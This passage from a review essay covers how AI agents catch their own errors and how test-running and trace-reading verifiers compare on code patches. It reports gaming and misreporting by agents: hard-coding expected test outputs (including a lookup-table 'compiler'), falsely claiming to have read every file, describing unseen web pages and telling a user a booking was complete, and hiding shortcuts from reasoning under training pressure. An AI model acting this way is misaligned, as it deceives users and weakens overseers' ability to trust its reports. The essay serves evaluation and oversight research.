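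The researchers built this last arrangement into the software that runs the model and tested it on complete tasks. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool faults, it raised the success rate on visible errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models of 32 and 70 billion. On another benchmark it made no measurable difference. The software inferred the type of error from its wording and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's errors. A harness that was given the type of every fault did 17 to 19 points better on ToolMaze, even though it left the advice in the tool's reply. Wrong advice can also do harm. If a payment went through but the confirmation got lost, an agent told to retry may charge the customer twice.

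### Drawing the wrong lesson from a failure

An agent may also respond to feedback but misunderstand what it shows. Rong He (2026) studied this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* using an agent's playbook, the written instructions it follows on every task. The experiment added three bad rules to a short playbook: round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, write counts in words, and answer navigation questions with "Returns" or "Does not return". The agent, Qwen3-4B, ignored the navigation rule. The other two cut its accuracy from 80% to 27% on arithmetic and from 90% to 0% on counting.

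The same model then acted as an editor. It received one randomly chosen question that the agent had failed, with the agent's response and the correct answer, and wrote a diagnosis and a new playbook. A rule counted as neutralised if the new playbook repaired at least half the failures that the rule had caused. The editor neutralised the rule in 44% of cases when it had seen a failure from the rule's own category, and in 16% when the failure came from outside that category. Relevant evidence helped, but even with it the editor failed to neutralise the rule in most cases.

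In five of six rounding failures, the editor noticed that the agent had rounded when the question didn't call for it, and restricted the rounding rule accordingly. None of the 12 revisions prompted by number-word failures neutralised the number-word rule, and two stated it more firmly. Seven of the diagnoses of these failures mentioned the rule, and six of those wrongly attributed the failure to the agent not following it. The agent had followed the rule by writing "five", but the correct answer was "5". No diagnosis identified either rule as wrong.

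The editor's original prompt included an instruction to keep the rules for formatting the final answer, which might have protected the number-word rule. But when a second prompt allowed changes to those rules, the editor still neutralised the number-word rule in only 1 of 11 cases. It seems to have treated the playbook as correct and attributed the errors to the agent's behaviour. A larger model might have identified the problem, since "five" and "5" appeared side by side in the evidence.

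Evidence of a failure can also get lost before it reaches the agent that makes the repair. The same paper analysed 145 changes by the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each change began with a randomly chosen task that the old agent had failed. The new agent solved that task 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the other tasks the old agent had failed, so the changes showed no sign of targeting the failures that prompted them. One model reads the record of the failure and writes a deliberately general proposal, and the agent that carries out the proposal never sees the failure.

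Even a revision that fixes the failure it responds to may do more harm than good. When the playbook contained no planted rules, Qwen3-4B started with 143 right answers and 37 wrong ones. About half of its revisions fixed the question that prompted them. But the average revision repaired about 10 of the wrong answers (28%) and broke about 44 of the right ones (31%), lowering accuracy by 19 points. Many revisions had rewritten a line that controlled the length and format of the answers. In a second experiment, where the editor couldn't change that line, the same model's revisions broke only 5% to 7% of right answers, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

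Stronger agents have similar trouble when they revise reports. In a test on ten reports, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3-deep-research acted on 80% of comments about content but broke 19.1% of what had been right. It acted on all the comments about format and broke 8.4%. When it reconsidered a report without comments, it broke 4.6%.

*Seq@K* (2026), which gives agents feedback over several attempts at the same task, found two kinds of failure. Some revisions changed the work without addressing the feedback. Others met every request in the feedback but, in doing so, broke a requirement that the previous attempt had satisfied.

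## Errors that the reasoning shows and the output hides

Better feedback can't help an agent find an error that leaves no sign in the output, such as the wrong-year figure on the sales slide. To find such errors, a reader needs the record of the run, which includes the reasoning trace, the agent's actions and the results it received. This record already exists, so the reader doesn't need to observe anything new.

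### Right answers from invalid steps

A solution can contain a false step and still end with the right answer. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reported that models often produced such solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Newer models still do this sometimes. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 difficult physics questions in numbered steps. LLMs looked for the first false step in all 237 solutions, physicists separately did the same for 174 of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step.

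Most of these steps did no harm. In eight cases, the model was only exploring a line of thought or corrected the error before the end. Another seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that didn't affect what the question asked for. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions. One of those questions asked which properties of a violin change when the player puts a mute on the bridge, and whether the last of them goes up or down. That property was a resonance frequency, but the model argued that an amplitude would fall, and answered "down". The answer was right by luck, because the mute's extra mass lowers the frequency too.

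The 16% figure depends on what counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false claim, even one the model later corrected, but not a plausible claim that lacked a proof. By contrast, the human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) forgave a small slip that was easy to fix, but rejected a proof that called a difficult step trivial or generalised from a pattern without justifying it.

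Eight models, each in a fresh context, then checked the physics solutions without seeing the official answers. On average, they flagged about half of the 24 solutions that had a right answer and a false step. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate overall, flagging 73% of all the faulty solutions and only 4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97% of the faulty solutions but also 92% of the sound ones, so its warnings were almost useless.

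Giving the readers the official answer mainly helped them spot wrong answers. They flagged 29.9 percentage points more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but 8.3 points fewer of the 24 that ended in a right one, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the official one, seven of the readers flagged these solutions 38.9 points less often than with no answer key. Readers could easily be given a wrong key by accident, since 16 of the 99 questions that the researchers examined closely had faulty official answers.

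Good presentation can hide a bad argument too. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a model grader without a reference solution overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points. Of the 20 largest disagreements about grades, 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental logical errors. The paper's own grader also made the opposite mistake, marking down proofs for false starts that the model had abandoned. A reader of a long trace has to work out which errors affect the final answer.

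Larger models seem to be better at finding errors in reasoning. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found that larger models checked the argument, while smaller ones inflated the grades of wrong proofs that resembled right ones. Kimi-K2.5 gave full marks in all 16 attempts to a proof that deserved 2 out of 7. The marking scheme accounted for nearly all of the excess marks, apparently because the model looked for something in the proof to match each item in the scheme instead of testing the reasoning.

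A new observation can expose some of these gaps. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 olympiad combinatorics problems. For half of them, the model had to write a proof and produce a required object, such as a colouring or a tiling, which a program then checked. When a proof was graded highly but its object failed the check, the proof often had a hidden gap, such as asserting that the object exists without saying how to build it.

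### Code that special-cases its tests

A program can pass a test without solving the problem if it contains the expected answer for that test's input. Suppose an agent can't get its median function to return 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, so it adds a line that returns 2.5 whenever it receives that list. The test then passes. The extra line is easy to see in a short program, but in a long one the quickest way to find it may be to read the agent's reasoning trace, if the agent wrote there that it would hard-code the expected result.

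*SpecBench* (2026) measures this behaviour by testing the programs that agents write. Agents receive a written specification and visible tests that try each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the same features, as a real user would. A program that follows the specification should pass both sets, so a gap between the two pass rates suggests that the agent aimed to pass the visible tests rather than follow the specification. All the leading agents scored near the maximum on the visible tests, but gaps remained, and smaller models had larger ones. One agent's supposed compiler was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

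Hidden tests can reveal special-casing without anyone reading the trace. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which used both hidden tests and LLM judges, no outright hack of a clearly worded problem passed every test. But some solutions, particularly Claude's, passed the hidden tests using heuristics, which are rules that work on many inputs without solving the general problem. When the tests don't expose a heuristic, someone has to read the code to find it, or read a trace in which the agent admits that the rule is a guess.

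Agents often don't report their own misbehaviour. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four reasoning models a tool for reporting misbehaviour, such as taking an answer from what looked like a leaked file. GPT-5 then read each whole session, including the reasoning, and decided which cases the model should have reported. When using the tool was optional, the models reported only about 16% of these cases, and none that GPT-5 rated as serious.

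Golchin and Wetter interpret this as unwillingness, because the models could use tools well. But a model may also fail to recognise that it has done anything wrong, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Any false alarms from GPT-5 would make the models' reporting look worse than it was.

### Checks that never happened

An agent may report that it ran the tests or read every file when it didn't. The report looks the same either way, but opening a file or running a test requires a tool call, so if the report is false, calls will be missing from the record. A program can often check for them without anyone judging whether the work is good.

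In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked which files twelve models had read in 1,140 file reviews. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a review of 240 mathematical proofs. Every commercial model had enough context to read all the files. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in a tool's output. Even by this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs.

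An LLM judge then compared each final report with the list of files the agent had read. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the report was misleading, because the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the unread files. The table shows the results for some of the models.

| Model | Runs that missed a file | Of these: admitted it | Said nothing | Claimed a complete review |
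|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| All twelve models | 67.9% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The agents therefore disclosed the gap in about a fifth of the incomplete runs. A developer can't rely on agents to disclose it, but can find it every time by making a comparison with the tool calls.

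The researchers had planted faults in the files, and agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. In another experiment, with six of the models, requiring the agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents raised the average share of files read from 86.9% to 97.3%, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The rates may be lower on easier work, because the researchers designed the tasks to be demanding and found that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

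A tool call that reads a file proves only that the text reached the agent. When a model was given a single faulty proof to approve, in some of its reports it restated the faulty step in a corrected form and then certified the proof. It also wrote in those reports that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Comparing the reports with the file would expose these errors, but checking the tool calls would not.

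An agent that acts on its own false reports can make further mistakes. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights on a website. Twice after clicking, it waited but didn't take the page snapshot it had been told to take, and described the page anyway. It then put two flights marked "confirmed" into a real calendar and told the user that the booking was complete. An LLM judge that read the tool calls could generally identify false claims of success like this. A new snapshot after the last click would have shown the agent whether the booking had gone through.

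Repeating the check that an agent claims to have run also finds errors. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten fixes that agents had announced in a shared log, where other agents could read and rely on the announcements. Four of the claims were false, though ten are too few to estimate a general rate.

### Assumptions about what the user wanted

Most requests leave some detail unspecified. If a manager asks for a slide showing how many stores a company has, an agent may decide not to count franchises. The slide will show a single number and no sign of that choice, but the reasoning trace may contain it. A reader can look for such decisions by checking whether the user stated each of the agent's premises.

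*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague requests into three groups. The agent asks the user a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing that anything was missing. If a manager asks for a number and the agent writes "excluding franchises" under it, the manager can correct that assumption without reading the trace.

An agent can also make an assumption that leads it to ignore something the user did state. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) calls this specification satisficing. The agent considers a choice that would meet a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. In the paper's formal definition, the agent accepts a choice if the choice meets the requirement under the premises the agent holds when it commits. These premises can include conclusions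 the agent drew while working that appear nowhere in the task description.

Suppose a user asks for a median function that must return `None` for an empty list. The agent considers handling that case, concludes that nobody will ever pass an empty list, and leaves it out. The function is correct if that assumption holds, and it passes every test on a list with at least one number. The reasoning trace shows that the agent considered the empty case and why it left it out.

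If the agent rereads its work with the same premise in mind, it will probably approve the function again. A separate reader who has the request can see that the request doesn't contain the premise. But this argument rests on the definition. A measured comparison would require giving the agent and the separate reader the same trace and request.

Asking the user is the most direct way for an agent to gather more evidence. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent gets incomplete requirements and can question a simulated client before it writes any software. The client has the full requirements and can confirm or correct the agent's interpretation. Another model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. The benchmark scores the agent's software separately from how well it answers questions about the requirements, so a misunderstanding can show up even if the software passes its tests.

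### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent can observe the result of sending a payment or deleting a folder, but by then it may be too late to undo the action. Any error has to be caught before the agent acts. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder of old sales files and writes in its reasoning that the company has a backup. If the record shows no tool call that checked for one, a reader has good reason to stop the deletion.

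*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking an agent's actions before they run. A verifier, which is an ordinary program with fixed rules, inspects the proposed action and the current state, then allows or refuses the action. A refusal is a clean failure, and the agent can try something else. In a silent failure, the action takes effect but the result isn't what the agent was supposed to achieve. The paper accepts some unnecessary refusals because the agent can recover from them, while it may not be able to recover from a silent failure.

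It measures this trade-off with two numbers. Applicability is the share of proposed actions that the verifier allows and that are right. Safety is 1 minus the share of allowed actions that fail silently. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 90 are right. A verifier that allows 80 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones has an applicability of 80% and a safety of 1 − 2/82, or 97.6%. A stricter verifier might allow 60 right actions and no wrong ones, which lowers applicability to 60% and raises safety to 100%. The developer sets a minimum safety and chooses the verifier settings that meet it with the highest applicability.

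Fixed rules can only check what is explicit in the action. A command to delete a folder includes the folder's name, but a click contains only coordinates, so the verifier also needs information about what is on the screen at those coordinates.

Other systems use a model for the check. *Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, a check for agents that must follow an organisation's policy. An LLM first turns the policy into questions. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, or proposes handing the customer over to someone else, a judge model answers the relevant questions with probabilities, and the check can intervene only on confident answers. Before a hand-over, it looks for required troubleshooting steps that the agent has skipped. If it finds a problem, the harness discards the proposal, gives the agent temporary feedback and asks for another proposal. Discarding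 the proposal may also make the agent less likely to copy it, which is a risk because Gumaan's small models copied their own failed calls.

ACCORD and the click critic of Lee and colleagues showed that separate readers can catch errors before an agent acts. The agent in the ACCORD experiments also benefited from checking its own actions, but only when it looked up new facts.

An agent or critic can often get those facts without any risk. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a critic works in a copy of the environment, where it may read anything but may not make changes. It has to compare the agent's work so far with the current state of the apps. If it finds an error, it gives the agent a corrected next step.

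### Errors that the trace never mentions

Rereading can find these errors only if the record contains some sign of them. If an agent hard-codes a test result without writing that down, rereading the trace won't help, though reading the code may. A skipped check is easier to find because the tool call is missing from the record, even if the agent never mentions skipping it.

Traces often omit what influenced an answer. Researchers usually measure this by adding a hint to a question, selecting the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Earlier research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that reasoning models still do better than models without reasoning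 training. The same review warns that a trace can appear faithful yet omit a key factor, and that how much a reader can learn from traces varies sharply between model families.

Training can make the omissions more common. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gave measurements from a small training run that was not part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

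Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by its reasoning alone would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

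Even so, the model mentioned nearly 89% of its shortcuts at the start of that run, compared with the 20% for hints. The measurements come from different models and tasks, but the kind of influence probably matters too. A shortcut in a program takes some planning, which a model tends to do in its trace, whereas a hint can change the final answer without changing any written step. MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark that Yeadon and colleagues discuss, supports this explanation. Its traces were less informative when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the reasoning.

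## Running tests and reading the record compared on the same code patches

Comparing testing and reading directly requires applying both to the same work. Coding agents make this fairly easy because an agent can attempt the same problem many times, and each attempt ends in a patch, a set of changes to the program's files. A verifier scores the patches and picks the best one, and the benchmark's hidden tests then show whether that patch is right. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest comparison of this kind.

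### Two verifiers and 26 attempts

An agent with 32 billion parameters attempted each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified 26 times. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the problems. At least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4% of the problems, which is the highest score possible when choosing one patch per problem.

One of the two verifiers runs tests. A testing agent explores the repository and writes a script of ten tests for the reported fault. The verifier also runs the repository's existing regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. A patch scores zero if another patch does better on the regression tests. Otherwise it scores one point for each new test it passes.

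The other verifier is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the problem, the final patch and the full record of the attempt, including the agent's thoughts, its actions and the results it received. It predicts YES or NO for whether the patch is right, and its score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)), a number between 0 and 1. It runs no code, but the researchers trained it on 5,700 earlier attempts that they had labelled right or wrong by running tests.

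| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Reading the patch alone | 37.6% |
| Reading the patch and the record without thoughts | 41.4% |
| Reading the patch and the full record | 42.8% |
| Running tests | 43.7% |
| Tests and reading combined | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The difference between 43.7% and 42.8% is four or five problems out of 500, so the two methods effectively tied. Each closed less than a third of the 30-point gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice, while the combination closed more than half. Both methods stopped improving after about ten attempts per problem, but the combination was still improving at 26, which suggests that the two methods made different mistakes.

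### Tests that could not tell patches apart

The bigger problem with the agent-written tests here was that they were uninformative, though such tests are often wrong too. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished right patches from wrong ones. Many passed on the original faulty program, so they didn't reproduce the fault. Many others failed even on the official fix, mainly because the tests had bugs. Tests of either kind tend to give right and wrong patches the same result. Because a patch's score is the number of tests it passes, patches often tied, and the verifier had no basis for choosing between them.

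The 20% figure depends on a strict definition. By the paper's formula, a test distinguishes the patches only if at least one right patch passes it and every wrong one fails, or the reverse. A test that rejects most of the wrong patches but lets one through doesn't count, even though it leaves fewer patches to choose from.

A few tests were "toxic", the paper's term for tests that at least one wrong patch passed and every right patch failed. Most problems had none, but for a small share of problems they made up as much as 10% of the tests, enough to rank a wrong patch first.

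### What the reading verifier relied on

To find out what the reading verifier used, Jain and colleagues trained versions of it with parts of the input missing. With the patch alone, it solved 37.6% of the problems, 5.2 points fewer than with the full record. Another version kept the agent's actions and observations but left out its thoughts (Jain, 2026, *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*). That version lost only 1.4 points. The other 3.8 points therefore came from the actions and observations, such as the output of scripts the agent had run.

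By another measure, however, the thoughts account for most of the record's value. The full version correctly classified 71.8% of individual attempts as right or wrong, compared with 68.8% without the thoughts and 68.0% with the patch alone. Both measures fell without the thoughts, so the thoughts helped overall, but the experiment doesn't settle which part of the record matters more.

The agent's thoughts can also mislead the verifier. In one case, the verifier approved a wrong patch for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The researchers checked which passages had received the most attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, and found that the top ones were confident statements by the agent, including "Great! The fix works." The agent had some grounds for this, because its own script had just printed "SUCCESS" for two examples, but neither exposed the remaining error.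 This is a single case, and attention is only a rough guide to what determines a model's output. Still, a verifier that gives weight to an agent's claims is vulnerable to false ones, and Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claim more checking than they did.

### The combined score

The combined method first makes a shortlist of the *n* patches that the reading verifier rates highest. If a patch on the shortlist passes *t* of the new tests and has a rating of *r*, its score is

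*t* + *r*

Every other patch scores minus infinity, which excludes it. The method also drops shortlisted patches that do worse than others on the regression tests. In the experiment, *n* was 13, half the number of attempts.

Suppose there are three patches, none of which breaks an existing test, and *n* = 2:

| Patch | New tests passed | Rating | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.9 | 8.9 |
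| B | 8 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| C | 9 | 0.1 | Excluded |

Patch A wins. Patch C would have won on tests alone, and also on the sum without a shortlist, where it would have scored 9.1. A rating can't exceed 1, so adding it to the number of tests passed only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number. The reading verifier's rating can therefore outweigh a test result only through the shortlist.

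Breaking ties mattered more than the shortlist. Without the shortlist, the combination still solved 49.8% of the problems, so breaking ties accounted for 6.1 of the 7.3 points gained over tests alone, and the shortlist for 1.2. This fits the finding that the tests' main weakness was failing to separate the patches.

Both kinds of test contributed. The reading verifier combined with only the regression tests reached 47.4%, and adding the new tests raised that by 3.6 points. Writing more tests was a better use of computation than writing more patches. Going from 16 to 21 patches per problem raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the testing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3% and usually took less computation. Jain reports a similar gain for a later agent, DeepSWE, which solved 42.2% of the problems in one attempt and 59% when the combined method chose among 16.

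### Choosing a patch is easier than repairing one

These results are about choosing among finished patches, which doesn't require locating or fixing an error. False alarms also do less harm in this task. Rejecting a correct patch does no harm if another correct patch is chosen, whereas an agent that receives a false alarm may break a working program. Both verifiers were separate from the agent, so the comparison doesn't show how well an agent would do by rereading its own record. And since the record contained observations, the experiment compared new test results with a mixture of reasoning and older observations, not with reasoning alone.

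*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an agent's own work. In its experiment, four models fixed software faults in a bare Linux system, without the software each project needs or a program to run its tests. Without these, the share of faults fixed across three benchmarks fell by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 13.9 at most. For GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four models, it fell by only 3 to 4 points. The agents could still run commands and short scripts, so they had some feedback from running code, but they evidently fixed most of these faults without running the project's tests. They may have remembered some of the fixes, since the public fixes may have been in their training data.

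### Stronger readers

Reading verifiers have improved a lot since Jain and colleagues tested theirs. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, December 2025) introduced one with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Like theirs, it reads the full record of an attempt and gives a probability that the patch is right. The paper compared it with older verifiers on three agents, with each verifier choosing among 32 attempts per problem. DeepSWE's testing and reading verifiers, improved versions of R2E-Gym's, scored within 1.4 points of each other for every agent. SWE-RM beat the best testing verifier by 4.6 to 7.4 points.

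Much of the improvement seems to come from how much text SWE-RM can take in. Earlier readers mostly accepted up to about 32,000 tokens. With that limit, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of the attempts and reached 67.4% on the strongest agent's patches. Raising the limit to 256,000 tokens let it score all of the attempts and reach 74.4%. This is good evidence that older readers were missing a lot of useful material, but it doesn't show that reading is inherently better than testing. The comparison was between a new reader and older test writers, and it included no method that combined SWE-RM with tests.

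Using a poor verifier to choose among patches can give worse results than making a single attempt. The strongest agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max, solved 67.0% of the problems in a single attempt, but only 65.0% to 66.2% when its patches were chosen by three of the four older verifiers. When most patches are right, a verifier has more chances to reject a right patch for a wrong one, much as revision does more damage to an agent that starts with high accuracy.

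Shum and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence when they trained an agent. With rewards based only on test results, the agent solved 51.8% of the problems. Adding SWE-RM's score to the reward raised this to 54.8%. With SWE-RM's score alone, the agent improved faster at first but ended up worse than with the combination. The researchers also compared two verifiers that read the record and were almost equally good at choosing patches. Training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The verifier used in the failed run was worse at separating correct from incorrect patches across the whole set, and its probabilities were less reliable. Because the agent learns from every score, picking the best patch tests only part of what a verifier has to do in training.

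### A checklist instead of tests

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, compared reading and testing while giving the two methods more similar resources. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository and wrote a checklist of what a good patch should do, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then read a patch and marked which items it met, and the patch's score was the weighted share of items met. In the testing method, Sonnet 4.5 had the same number of turns to explore the repository but wrote tests instead of a checklist.

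The researchers gave GPT-5 the problem, the checklist and the final patch, but withheld the agent's record because Jain and colleagues had found that an agent's thoughts could sway a verifier. Leaving out the record removed the agent's confident claims, but also the observations that seem to have helped the earlier reader.

The table sets these results beside those of the earlier studies. For SWE-RM, the testing column shows the best of the testing verifiers.

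| Study | Agent that wrote the patches | Attempts | Single attempt | Tests | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | R2E-Gym 32B | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% |
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 54.6% | 62.0% |
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 67.6% | 74.6% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 33.6% | 40.6% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 16 | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |

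The checklist beat the tests by 7.0 and 5.2 points. Part of the lead may come from GPT-5, which the testing method didn't use. GPT-5 also beat the tests, by 3.5 and 1.2 points, when it read the problem and the patch and judged whether the patch was right without a checklist. The testing method, as the paper describes it, ran only newly written tests. Regression tests added about 4.5 points to R2E-Gym's combination, so including them might have narrowed the gap. Again, a simple combination of tests and checklist did better than either alone.

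Exploring the repository also helped the reader. Sonnet 4.5 wrote checklist items that named the class and the method to add when it could explore the repository, but only vague ones when it couldn't, such as "the patch should target the code handling certain operators". Checklists written without access to the repository lowered the results by 4.0 points for one agent and 1.4 for the other.

The checklist was also cheaper, at $0.293 per problem compared with $0.515 for tests. All of the saving came from writing the checklist, which cost $0.245, compared with $0.499 for writing tests. Scoring each patch cost more with the checklist ($0.003) than with tests ($0.001), because a model has to read every patch. At those prices, tests would become cheaper at about 127 patches per problem, compared with the 16 used in this experiment.

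A reader can also object to a patch that passes the official tests. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved certain figures, because one part of the program passed an empty value to another part that needed a drawing object. The agent's patch returned a zero-size box whenever the object was missing. This stopped the crash and passed every test, but it didn't fix the cause, and it scored low on the checklist.

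Such objections are right only about half the time. The researchers had GPT-5 examine cases where a patch passed the official tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed items as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were redundant, required one particular fix, or conflicted with the specification or the tests.

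Choosing among attempts adds less when the attempts are already good. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one attempt per problem from each of three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The models solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on average, and picking a correct patch whenever there was one would have solved 84.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, the chosen patches solved 78.2%. This was a quarter of the possible gain over the average, and it solved seven more problems than always taking the patch from Opus 4.5.

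### Working out what a test would do

A model can also try to predict a test's result by tracing the code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 two patches for the same bug and asked whether they would pass and fail the same tests. The model could search the repository and read the tests, but couldn't run the project.

In one example, both patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year in Django, a web framework. One called a function named `format`. With an ordinary prompt, the model assumed this was Python's built-in function and concluded that the patches were equivalent. But the file defined its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when given a number. Running the patch would have exposed the crash at once, while a model that only read the code had to look up the function's definition to find it.

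The researchers therefore made the model fill in a template. It had to state what each patch changed, trace each test through the code, and give evidence for its conclusion. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, this raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, while the average number of steps rose from 10 to 28. About half of the remaining errors were real differences the model had missed. In a more practical task, Opus 4.5 compared 200 patches by an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, half right and half wrong, with the official fixes. Its accuracy was 86.0% in a single response, 87.0% when it could explore the repository, and 93.0% when it also used the template.

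The 93% depends on the model having the official fix and the code of the tests that decide whether a patch is right, which an agent fixing a new fault wouldn't have. Even with both, the model made mistakes in reading code. It sometimes assumed what a function did without following the code all the way through, or guessed from the function's name when the source of an outside library wasn't available. At other times, it noticed a real difference but wrongly decided that no test would be affected.

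Dockerless, the verifier built by Zeng and colleagues, also needs an official fix. It writes two to four questions about a patch, such as whether the change could break another part of the program, and sends a separate agent to search the repository for each answer. It then estimates the probability that the patch is right. On attempts from SWE-bench Verified, its AUROC was 0.810, compared with 0.643 for R2E-Gym's reader and 0.759 for GPT-5.4. Without the questions, Dockerless still scored 0.783, so most of its lead over R2E-Gym's reader must come from other things, probably including its training and the official fix, which the older reader didn't have.

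Reading a patch can take longer than testing it. During training, Dockerless took about three minutes to score each patch, more than the tests needed, but this made little difference overall because the agent took about 38 minutes to write each one. Reading does avoid having to install the right software for every project before its tests can run, which even automated systems manage for only a limited share of repositories. The agent trained with Dockerless scores as its reward solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, almost as much as the 62.4% solved by the agent trained with real tests.

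### What newer models' tests accept and reject

Test writers have improved too, though the latest evidence comes from harder problems. For *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 problems and ran the tests on 82,579 patches from other agents. They removed problems whose faults every test writer in a trial could easily reproduce. The table shows three of the strongest models and an older one.

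| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

How much this matters depends on what the tests are used for. If an agent has written 100 patches, 20 of them correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tests perform at these average rates, about 10 correct patches and 9 wrong ones will pass. A developer choosing among the passing patches has roughly an even chance of getting a correct one, up from one in five. But an agent that revises every failing patch will also rework the other 10 correct ones to satisfy tests that wrongly reject them.

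The averages also don't show how rarely a set of tests gets everything right. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best record, only 9.2% of the problems had tests that reproduced the fault, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one.

Some of these errors are disagreements about behaviour the problem never specified. One bug in Caddy, a web server, prevented users from setting several default network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests didn't check the order of the addresses, but the official tests did, so a patch that officially counted as wrong passed GPT-5.6 Sol's tests. Its tests also required an error message when the setting was empty, so a patch that officially counted as right failed them. The bug report mentioned neither the order nor the empty setting, so running more tests couldn't have shown which behaviour the users wanted.

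### Human readers and testers

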